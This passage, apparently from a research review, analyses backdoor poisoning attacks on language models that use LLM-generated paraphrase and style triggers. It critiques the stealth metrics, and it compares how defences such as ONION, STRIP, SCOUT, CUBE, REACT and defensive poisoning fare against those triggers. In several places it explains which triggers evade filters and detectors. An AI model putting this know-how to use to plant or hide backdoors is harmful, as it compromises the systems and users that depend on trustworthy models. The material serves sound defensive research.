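ChatGPT's paraphrases have the lowest perplexity on every dataset, averaging 37.6. The fixed sentence averages 111.5, back-translation 141.5 and the syntactic trigger 147.6. The paper treats lower perplexity as better, but to blend in, poisoned texts should have perplexity close to that of the clean texts, which average 92.4. ChatGPT's average is far below that. On SST-2, the fixed sentence changes the perplexity by about 3%, while ChatGPT cuts it by two thirds. The fixed sentence is also closer to the clean figure on AG News and Yelp, and on the other two datasets the two triggers are about equally far from it.

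Grammar errors show a similar pattern. ChatGPT's paraphrases of IMDB reviews contain three errors on average, compared with ten in the clean, human-written reviews.

The grammar figures for the inserted triggers are hard to believe. On IMDB, adding "I watched this 3D movie" supposedly raises the average number of errors from 10.0 to 27.4, but a correct five-word sentence can't contain 17 errors. The researchers may have run the grammar checker on differently formatted texts. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* uses nearly the same sentence and finds that it changes the number of errors by at most 0.3. ChatGPT's large advantage in grammar over the fixed sentence is therefore probably an artefact.

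Similarity to the original text averages 0.92 for the fixed sentence, 0.83 for back-translation, 0.78 for ChatGPT and 0.72 for the syntactic trigger. Du and colleagues also claim that their generated triggers preserve meaning. Similarity helps to show whether the original label still applies, but it is a poor measure of how noticeable the trigger is, because someone who inspects training data normally sees only the poisoned version and can't compare it with the original.

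*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* also compares the sentence structures in the poisoned SST-2 and AG News training sets with those in 1,000 clean validation texts. The score is a cross-entropy, which rises when the training set contains structures that are rare in the clean texts. On AG News, it is 1.21 for clean training data, 1.24 with ChatGPT's paraphrases and 1.34 with the syntactic trigger. On SST-2, the figures are 1.65, 1.64 and 1.73. Unlike low perplexity, this score directly compares the training data with clean text, and by this measure the paraphrases blend in well. However, it covers only sentence structure, so ChatGPT's unusual vocabulary would not affect it.

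### Scores for requested styles

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* reports how much each attack changes the average perplexity (again under GPT-2) and number of grammar errors. Each cell gives the change in perplexity, then the change in errors.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | ToxiGen | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +488 / +0.7 | +1,073 / +0.8 | +200.8 / +0.7 | +14.6 / +0.4 |
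| Fixed sentence | −146 / +0.1 | −2,179 / +0.1 | +59.9 / 0.0 | +24.3 / −0.3 |
| Syntactic trigger | −133 / +0.6 | −2,603 / +3.0 | +27.0 / +2.7 | +148.9 / +5.8 |
| Biblical style, older style-transfer model | −119 / −0.2 | −2,240 / −0.7 | −5.1 / −1.3 | −12.1 / −0.9 |
| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | −224 / −0.4 | −2,871 / −1.0 | −56.1 / −1.6 | −16.1 / −1.9 |
| "Gen-Z" style, GPT-3.5 | −268 / −0.6 | −2,859 / +0.4 | −63.7 / −1.1 | +21.0 / +0.8 |
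| Sports commentator, GPT-3.5 | −312 / −0.4 | −2,888 / −0.3 | −54.6 / −1.0 | −3.2 / −1.0 |
| No requested style, GPT-3.5 | −363 / −1.3 | −2,829 / −1.1 | −47.0 / −1.8 | −17.6 / −1.8 |

GPT-3.5's texts have lower perplexity than the fixed sentence in every column, and the paper concludes that they are more natural than the older attacks and even the original texts. But by the same measure, film reviews in biblical English are also more natural than the original reviews, so lower perplexity is weak evidence of naturalness.

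The problem is even clearer with the fixed sentence. In the paper's example, it interrupts a phrase and makes the review ungrammatical. Yet such insertions lower average perplexity on SST-2 by 146 and add only 0.1 grammar errors.

The huge drops on HSOL, a collection of abusive and ordinary tweets, probably come from a small number of very strange texts. Take a tweet of four word pieces that GPT-2 finds so unlikely that the perplexity is 10,000. Adding six ordinary pieces, each with a probability of 1 in 50, changes the perplexity to

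$$\left(10{,}000^{4}\times 50^{6}\right)^{1/10}\approx 416$$

The tweet is as strange as before and now contains an irrelevant remark, but its score has fallen by more than 9,000. A few such tweets can dominate a dataset's average. Medians, or averages of log perplexity, would have been less sensitive to them.

The scores also can't be compared between papers. On SST-2, the fixed sentence raises perplexity by about 7 in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* and lowers it by 146 in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*. Both papers use GPT-2 as the scoring model, but they evidently measured the texts differently. The second paper's drop of 363 would be impossible in the first, where clean text averages a perplexity of only 234.9.

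Two other measures in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* give the opposite ranking: the similarity of each poisoned text to its original, and MAUVE, which measures how far apart two collections of texts are. On both, attacks that insert a word or sentence stay closer to the clean data than attacks that rewrite the text. So rewriting can improve fluency scores while making the poisoned data less like the clean data.

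### Why low perplexity does not mean natural

Let Q be the distribution of triggered texts and M the model that scores them, usually GPT-2. For texts of m words, the average logarithm of perplexity is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\ln \mathrm{PPL}_M(x)\big]=\frac{H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M)}{m}$$

The entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the texts would be to someone who knew exactly how the generator works. The KL divergence measures how much the generator's distribution over texts differs from the scoring model's. Neither term involves human readers, and an attacker can lower the score by reducing either one.

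Repetition, a habit of Li and colleagues' LSTM, lowers the first term. Suppose a ten-word clause has a perplexity of 60 and the generator writes it three times in a row. If GPT-2 recognises the pattern and gives each repeated word a probability of one half, the perplexity of all 30 words is

$$\left(60^{10}\times 2^{20}\right)^{1/30}\approx 6.2$$

The repetitive version scores almost ten times better than the single clause, although readers would prefer the single clause. Beam search and nucleus decoding also lower the first term, because they favour likely words.

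The second term, the KL divergence, is smaller for text from the scoring model's own family. It is zero when GPT-2 scores text sampled from its own unmodified probabilities. Suppose GPT-2's prose and human prose both have an entropy of 3 nats per word, and human prose has a divergence of 1 nat per word from GPT-2. GPT-2's text then has a typical perplexity of about 20 and the human text about 55, even though the two are equally unpredictable in themselves. This bias favours TrojanLM, NURA and Li and colleagues' PPLM attack, whose generators are all built on GPT-2. It may also favour ChatGPT, a later model from the same company, but ChatGPT differs much more from GPT-2, so its low scores are probably due more to its predictable prose.

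Perplexity also depends on formatting. GPT-2 assigns low probability to ordinary human sentences in SST-2 because of the dataset's odd formatting, so a rewrite with normal formatting can improve the score without changing a word. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* notes more generally, in its limitations section, that text with good perplexity and grammar scores may still be less natural in the context of the original dataset.

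### Readers who see many texts

All of TrojanLM's workers judged sentences or passages one at a time, but someone who checks training data reads many. Take Dai and Chen's experiment, in which 100 of 10,000 reviews contained the same trigger sentence. A person who reads 300 reviews at random will find three copies on average. The probability of seeing at least two is

$$1-0.99^{300}-300\times 0.01\times 0.99^{299}\approx 0.80$$

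A careful reader could notice a repeated remark even if it looked harmless the first time. Input-specific triggers avoid repeating a whole sentence, though a phrase that the generator overuses might still reveal the attack. Avoiding this repetition is probably the largest advantage of generated triggers against human readers, but none of these human studies measured it. To measure it, researchers would have to give people a set of mostly clean texts, ask them to flag anything suspicious, and compare the results for fixed and generated triggers. They would also need to record how often people flag clean texts, because someone who suspects tampering may find many genuine reviews odd.

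The table lists who or what judged the text in each study and what the generated text gained.

| Study | Raters | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, fluency | 70 crowd workers | Generated sentences and perturbed real ones | 1.03 points out of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fluency | The same 70 workers | Generated sentences and natural ones | 0.07 points, within chance |
| Zhang and colleagues, fit to context | The same 70 workers | Generated sentences and the real neighbouring ones | 0.56 points, with easy keywords |
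| Zhang and colleagues, changed answers | 80 crowd workers | The same text with and without the trigger | No rival trigger; outcomes changed in 16% and 21% of cases |
| Zhang and colleagues, completed text | 55 crowd workers | The victim's non-toxic output and natural text | None; 0.25 points worse |
| *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, labels | Five graduate students | GPT-3.5's rewrites and those of older attacks | Fewest wrong labels; naturalness not rated |
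| *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, text scores | None | GPT-3.5's biblical style and a fixed sentence, on SST-2 | Perplexity falls by 224 instead of 146 |
| *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, text scores | None | ChatGPT's paraphrases and a fixed sentence, five datasets | Perplexity of 37.6 instead of 111.5, but clean text has 92.4 |
| Li and colleagues, text statistics | None | Generated sentences and human ones | No measure of what readers notice |

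## Tests with text filters and backdoor detectors

A program can check far more text than a person can. Some defences examine only the text, some measure how the victim model responds to it, and others retrain the model to remove any backdoor. Researchers designed many of these defences to counter rare words and fixed sentences, so success against those triggers is weak evidence that a defence works against generated ones.

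### Deleting words and counting phrases

ONION, a filter from 2021, uses the deletion test described earlier, with GPT-2 supplying the perplexities. The suspicion score of the i-th word is

$$s_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(x\setminus w_i)$$

where x∖w_i is the text x without that word. ONION deletes the words with high scores before the victim model reads the text. In the earlier example, a rare word raised the perplexity from 2.8 to 9.1, so its score would be 6.3.

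ONION finds little to flag in a fluent sentence because the words make one another more probable. Deleting "umbrella" from "My umbrella is green" leaves "My is green", which is less probable than the full sentence, so the word's score is probably negative. The sentence may be unrelated to the review around it, but ONION could detect that only by deleting the whole sentence at once.

Fixed trigger sentences, like generated ones, mostly survive the ONION filter. In *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, ONION lowered the fixed sentence's attack success rate by at most 10 points on any of the four datasets. The largest drop for GPT-3.5's Bible, Gen-Z and sports-commentator styles was 6 points. Only rewriting without a requested style became much less effective, with its success rate falling from 39.7% to 21.8% on SST-2.

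*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for ONION against the same fixed sentence. On AG News, ONION reduced the success rate from 100% to 8% or 12%, depending on the victim model, while in the other paper the rate stayed at 99.9%. The victims and poisoning rates differed, but the gap may have a simpler explanation. Afane and colleagues describe ONION as measuring how the model's predictions change when a word is removed, which is not what the filter does. If they also ran it that way, their figures are for a different defence.

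*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* tested instruction-tuned models with a version of BGMAttack in which GPT-4o paraphrases the instructions, and ONION had mixed results against it. When the backdoor made the model give abusive answers, ONION lowered the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 53.7% on Llama 2 and from 60.6% to 31.8% on Qwen3. When the backdoor made the model refuse to answer, the success rate hardly changed on Llama 2 and rose from 35.8% to 55.0% on Qwen3.

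ONION's deletions may have caused some of those refusals. In the same paper, a clean Llama 2 refused 33% of instructions after the syntactic attack had rewritten them, probably because the rewriting often garbled the question. Deleting words can also garble a question, and a resulting refusal counts as a successful attack even if the backdoor didn't cause it.

A filter that counts repeated phrases is more likely to catch fixed sentences. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that both their generated triggers and a fixed sentence passed a perplexity check. Counting short word sequences then exposed the fixed sentence, because it recurred throughout the poisoned data, but not the generated triggers. This is the clearest advantage of input-specific triggers over fixed ones in tests with text filters. The advantage may be smaller for generators that reuse the same few phrases, as Li and colleagues'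 LSTM did.

### Filtering out machine-written text

If a trigger consists of a generator's habits, a defender might try to remove all machine-written text from the training data. The difficulty is that most machine-written text is innocent. Take a set of 10,000 documents, with figures chosen purely for illustration. Language models wrote 3,100 of them, of which 100 are poisoned and 3,000 are harmless. People wrote the other 6,900. A detector recognises 95% of the machine-written documents and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, so it flags

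$$0.95\times 3{,}100+0.01\times 6{,}900=2{,}945+69=3{,}014$$

documents. Only 95 of these, or 3.2%, are poisoned. A better detector would hardly help. Even a perfect one would flag 3,100 documents, and still only 3.2% of them would be poisoned, because it answers the question of who wrote a text and not whether someone tampered with it. If the 3,000 harmless documents had come from people instead, the original detector would flag 194 documents, and about half would be poisoned.

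Deleting everything the detector flags would leave only five poisoned documents, probably too few for a backdoor, but it would also remove 30% of the data. The defender could instead check the flagged documents for wrong labels. Suppose a clean classifier disagrees with the labels of 90% of the flagged poisoned documents and 5% of the other flagged documents. The check would then pick out about 86 poisoned documents and 146 harmless ones, few enough to read. But this check depends on wrong labels, so it would do little against clean-label attacks such as LLMBkd.

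The assumed 95% is also more realistic for whole-text paraphrases than for added sentences. A long review with one generated sentence is mostly human writing, so a detector that scores the whole review could easily miss that sentence.

### Mixing texts to test the victim's reaction

STRIP looks for inputs whose predictions hardly change when other inputs are mixed in. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to text for their tests of TrojanLM. They randomly dropped half the words of an input, cut the rest into three to five pieces, and inserted the pieces in order into a clean reference text. The victim model then classified the mixture.

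STRIP measures the victim's certainty by the entropy of its prediction. For two classes, with probability p for one of them, it is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

STRIP flags inputs whose mixtures have unusually low entropy. For example, a prediction of 98% toxic has an entropy of 0.14, and one of 70% has an entropy of 0.88. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly flagged 5% of clean comments. The table gives the share of triggered comments that it caught.

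| Victim | Keywords | TrojanLM, non-toxic | TrojanLM, toxic | Random insertion, non-toxic | Random insertion, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | One noun | 43.5% | 5.5% | 90.3% | 65.8% |
| BERT | Noun and verb | 44.1% | 58.8% | 91.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT | Noun and adjective | 55.8% | 70.9% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| XLNet | One noun | 52.0% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 52.3% |
| XLNet | Noun and verb | 39.3% | 46.0% | 58.5% | 21.8% |
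| XLNet | Noun and adjective | 67.0% | 47.7% | 46.8% | 21.2% |

The paper describes "non-toxic" and "toxic" as the inputs in one place and as the attacker's targets in another, so it is unclear which direction of attack each column covers.

On BERT, generated sentences hide the keywords from STRIP better than random insertion does in every comparison. The 5.5% detection rate is barely above the 5% of clean comments that STRIP flags by mistake, so STRIP did little better than chance in that case. On XLNet, however, STRIP caught a larger share of comments made with TrojanLM than with random insertion in four of the six comparisons. The advantage therefore depends on the victim model, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why.

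The mixing step drops a noun half the time in either attack, so losing the keyword can't explain the gap for single nouns on BERT. Perhaps TrojanLM's victim models learned the noun as part of a natural sentence, which the mixing breaks up, while those trained with random insertion learned to recognise it without that context.

On BERT, STRIP caught more of TrojanLM's two-keyword comments than of its one-keyword comments. This is hard to explain because the mixing keeps both keywords only a quarter of the time, so a victim model that requires both should often behave normally and escape detection. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the more complicated trigger pattern, but that doesn't explain why a trigger that the mixing usually breaks would be easier to catch.

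*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* also tests STRIP on styles that run through the whole text. With STRIP applied, the biblical style still had a success rate of at least 96% on all four datasets. The only large drop was for Gen-Z style on SST-2, from 96.6% to 75.9%. STRIP's limited effect is plausible because a style has no single word or phrase that could dominate when the text is mixed with ordinary prose.

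### Searching for trigger words

Neural Cleanse searches a model for a trigger without needing any triggered inputs. Zhang and colleagues' version looks for a word vector that changes the model's predictions for 100 clean texts when inserted into them, then lists the real words nearest to that vector. When the trigger keyword was a single noun and the model was BERT, the keyword was among the 20 nearest words for 25% of TrojanLM's backdoors and 75% of those made by random insertion. Each percentage seems to cover only eight backdoors, which would be two and six successes.

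SCOUT, the defence that Afane and colleagues propose, searches the training data for words with too much influence. It first trains a small temporary classifier on part of the data, poison included. For each word w in a text x that carries the target label c, it computes

$$S(w,x,c)=f(x)[c]-f(x\setminus w)[c]$$

where f(x)[c] is the classifier's raw score for the target label. SCOUT averages this difference over all the texts that contain the word. It treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers and deletes the target-class texts in which they appear. The victim then trains on what remains.

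SCOUT doesn't depend on fluency, so it can find a trigger that reads naturally. Afane and colleagues test this with three attacks whose triggers fit the subject of the text: the name of an invented social network in texts about mental health, the word "fever" in descriptions of symptoms, and terms related to eyesight in questions to a medical chatbot. With SCOUT, the first two attacks still succeeded 25% to 44% of the time, compared with 51% to 76% with ONION.

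None of the three attacks has a language model write a new trigger for each input, so they provide little evidence about input-specific triggers. The nearest case in the paper is an older attack that rewrites whole texts in biblical style. With SCOUT applied, that attack still succeeded 42% to 67% of the time, compared with 0% to 27% for the fixed sentence. Another defence did better than SCOUT in three of the six tests with biblical style.

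SCOUT is weak against style triggers because it removes only one word at a time. If a single keyword adds 4 points to the target label's score, removing it causes an obvious drop. When 20 slightly unusual words add 0.2 points each, their total influence is the same, but removing any one of them barely changes the score. SCOUT should also struggle with continuations and paraphrases marked only by a generator's writing habits, though Afane and colleagues do not test any.

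### Cleaning the data and adding counter-examples

CUBE also cleans the training data but works on whole texts instead of words. It groups the samples in each class by how the trained model represents them internally, keeps the largest group and removes the rest. Poisoned samples should form a separate group because the model has learned to treat them differently from clean samples in the class.

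REACT can be used only after someone has noticed an attack and collected examples of it. The defender produces new texts in the same style, gives them a label other than the attacker's target, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, which proposes REACT, calls these texts antidotes. They work like TrojanLM's counter-examples, by making the style a poor predictor of the target label, but here they benefit the defender.

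The table compares the two on the largest dataset, AG News, and on SST-2. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defence, with CUBE, and with REACT. For REACT, the researchers added eight antidotes for every ten poisoned samples, or about 860 news articles and 55 film reviews.

| Trigger | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 100% / 99.9% / 15.0% | 86.1% / 91.4% / 22.1% |
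| Biblical style, GPT-3.5 | 99.9% / 17.6% / 37.7% | 96.7% / 55.5% / 50.7% |
| No requested style, GPT-3.5 | 96.1% / 45.2% / 32.7% | 39.7% / 33.8% / 21.7% |
| "Gen-Z" style, GPT-3.5 | 99.6% / 14.2% / 30.7% | 96.6% / 96.2% / 56.2% |
| Sports commentator, GPT-3.5 | 99.4% / 72.5% / 35.9% | 97.5% / 78.7% / 58.9% |

On AG News, CUBE detected much of the poisoned text generated by GPT-3.5 but almost none of the text poisoned with a fixed sentence. This is possibly because GPT-3.5 rewrites the whole article, which may set it apart from the rest of its class, while the fixed sentence changes only a few words.

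CUBE was much less reliable on the smaller datasets. On the two abuse-detection datasets, HSOL and ToxiGen, the biblical-style attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time despite CUBE. At a poisoning rate of 1%, each of the three smaller datasets contains only about 60 to 70 poisoned texts, which may be too few to form a separate group.

REACT reduced the attack success rate of GPT-3.5's texts to 31–38% on AG News, 5–40% on HSOL, 16–27% on ToxiGen and 22–59% on SST-2. The paper's claim that REACT beats every other defence is slightly too strong, since CUBE did better against the biblical and Gen-Z styles on AG News. The comparison also favours REACT, because only REACT uses advance knowledge of the attacker's style.

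That knowledge may be hard to get when triggers are input-specific. REACT needs several triggered inputs that the model has misclassified, and the defender has to recognise what they share. This is easy for biblical prose but much harder for plain GPT-3.5 paraphrases, where each misclassification may look like an ordinary mistake.

### Unlearning a known trigger

Once defenders know a trigger, they can train the model to behave normally when it appears. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this defense by adding known triggers to clean prompts and continuing the training with clean preference data. When the trigger is a fixed sentence, one example reveals all of it. The researchers' generator produces a different trigger for each prompt, so they assumed that the defender had found some of these triggers (1,000 in one test). The generated triggers were still harder to remove than the fixed sentence.

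The researchers ran this experiment with a version of the attack that always puts its trigger at the start of the prompt, which should have made the defender's task easier. In several other tests, the generated triggers had no such advantage. Both kinds of trigger still worked when prompts were translated into another language and back, and when the model had safety training before or after the attack. Latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to behave well while an opponent disturbs its internal activations, sharply reduced the success of both. This defence can be used without knowing the trigger's wording, so varying the wording doesn't protect the attacker.

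*AutoBackdoor* reports that its attacks often still succeeded more than 60% of the time after four kinds of defence: further fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the model's weights), purifying the generated output, and keeping neighbouring layers consistent. Each attack reuses one phrase, so the result concerns static triggers, not ones that change with the input.

### Adding backdoors in order to remove them

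Two defences from 2026 plant a backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor. In the first step of *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, called defensive poisoning, the defender adds four short strings to the training data as triggers, each in 1% of the samples, and pairs them with meaningless sequences of words. The model learns these backdoors together with the attacker's.

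In a second step, the defender fine-tunes the model on 128 clean samples, few enough to check by hand. The training loss for this step is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

where CE is the usual loss on a clean instruction x and its answer y, x_d is the instruction with one of the defender's triggers, and y_d is the meaningless response. Here π is the probability the model gives to a response, σ is the logistic function, which increases with its input, and λ is a weight of 0.1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the normal answer even when the defender's trigger is present.

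The paper gives some evidence that the two sets of backdoors become linked. The attacker's and defender's triggers cause shifts in the model's internal state that overlap by 25% for abusive answers and 37% for refusals, compared with about 0.1% or less for randomly chosen directions.

One of the four attacks used to test this defence uses GPT-4o's paraphrases as triggers. The table compares these triggers with the fixed sentence at a poisoning rate of 20%. "Clean fine-tuning" means further training on the same 128 clean samples without any planted backdoors.

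| Victim and behaviour | Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, abusive answers | GPT-4o paraphrase | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, abusive answers | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, abusive answers | GPT-4o paraphrase | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, abusive answers | Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
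| Llama 2 7B, refusals | GPT-4o paraphrase | 87.0% | 50.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusals | Fixed sentence | 86.7% | 85.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, refusals | GPT-4o paraphrase | 35.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, refusals | Fixed sentence | 85.8% | 83.0% | 0.9% |

Defensive poisoning works against both triggers, but it is hardly necessary against the paraphrase. In three of the four cases, ordinary training on 128 clean samples nearly removed the paraphrase backdoor but left the fixed-sentence backdoor almost intact. Clean training also weakened paraphrase triggers more than fixed sentences in the BERT classifiers of *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*. The same pattern in the much larger models here suggests that paraphrase backdoors are more fragile.

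Clean fine-tuning also did less damage than defensive poisoning to Qwen3's normal performance. After the paraphrase attack with abusive answers, the model correctly followed 86.7% of clean instructions with clean fine-tuning and 76.6% with defensive poisoning.

The paraphrase attack also makes the victim model worse at following ordinary instructions, which an owner would notice. A clean Llama 2 followed 57.8% of them correctly, compared with 45.0% after the refusal attack with the fixed sentence and 16.5% after the refusal attack with paraphrases. The most likely reason is false activation, where the model refuses many ordinary requests because they resemble GPT-4o's prose, but the paper doesn't report the refusal rate on clean instructions.

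Defensive poisoning seems sensitive to its settings. On a smaller Qwen3 model backdoored to give abusive answers, four defensive triggers reduced the paraphrase attack's success rate to 0.5%. With six, the paraphrase attack succeeded 38.5% of the time and the fixed sentence 97.2%. The paper suggests that too many planted triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a single backdoor with the same goal as the attacker's. If the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, the defender first trains the model to comply when a known word is present, then trains it to refuse despite that word. They found that backdoors with the same goal shift the model's later layers in similar directions, even when one trigger is a word and the other a style.

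Their unknown triggers include two kinds of generated text: requests that a small GPT-2 model rewrote in Shakespeare's style, and requests that GPT-4o rewrote in a particular sentence structure. They did not test plain paraphrases or sentences written to fit the context. The table gives success rates on Llama-3.1 8B when the defender receives a model that already has a backdoor. BEEAR, an existing defence, searches for changes to the model's internal state that make it comply, then trains it to refuse despite them.

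| Unknown trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespeare style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Required sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The last step of the dummy-backdoor method also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so the comparison with ordinary refusal training is important. Refusal training alone barely reduced the Shakespeare trigger's effect, so the planted backdoor must also contribute to the defence. The figures come from 99 test prompts and one training run each, but the differences are large, and Iwahana and colleagues found similar reductions on Qwen and Mistral models. They did not test backdoors designed to evade this defence.

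The defender has to guess the attacker's goal correctly. When the dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy backdoor barely weakened the unknown one.
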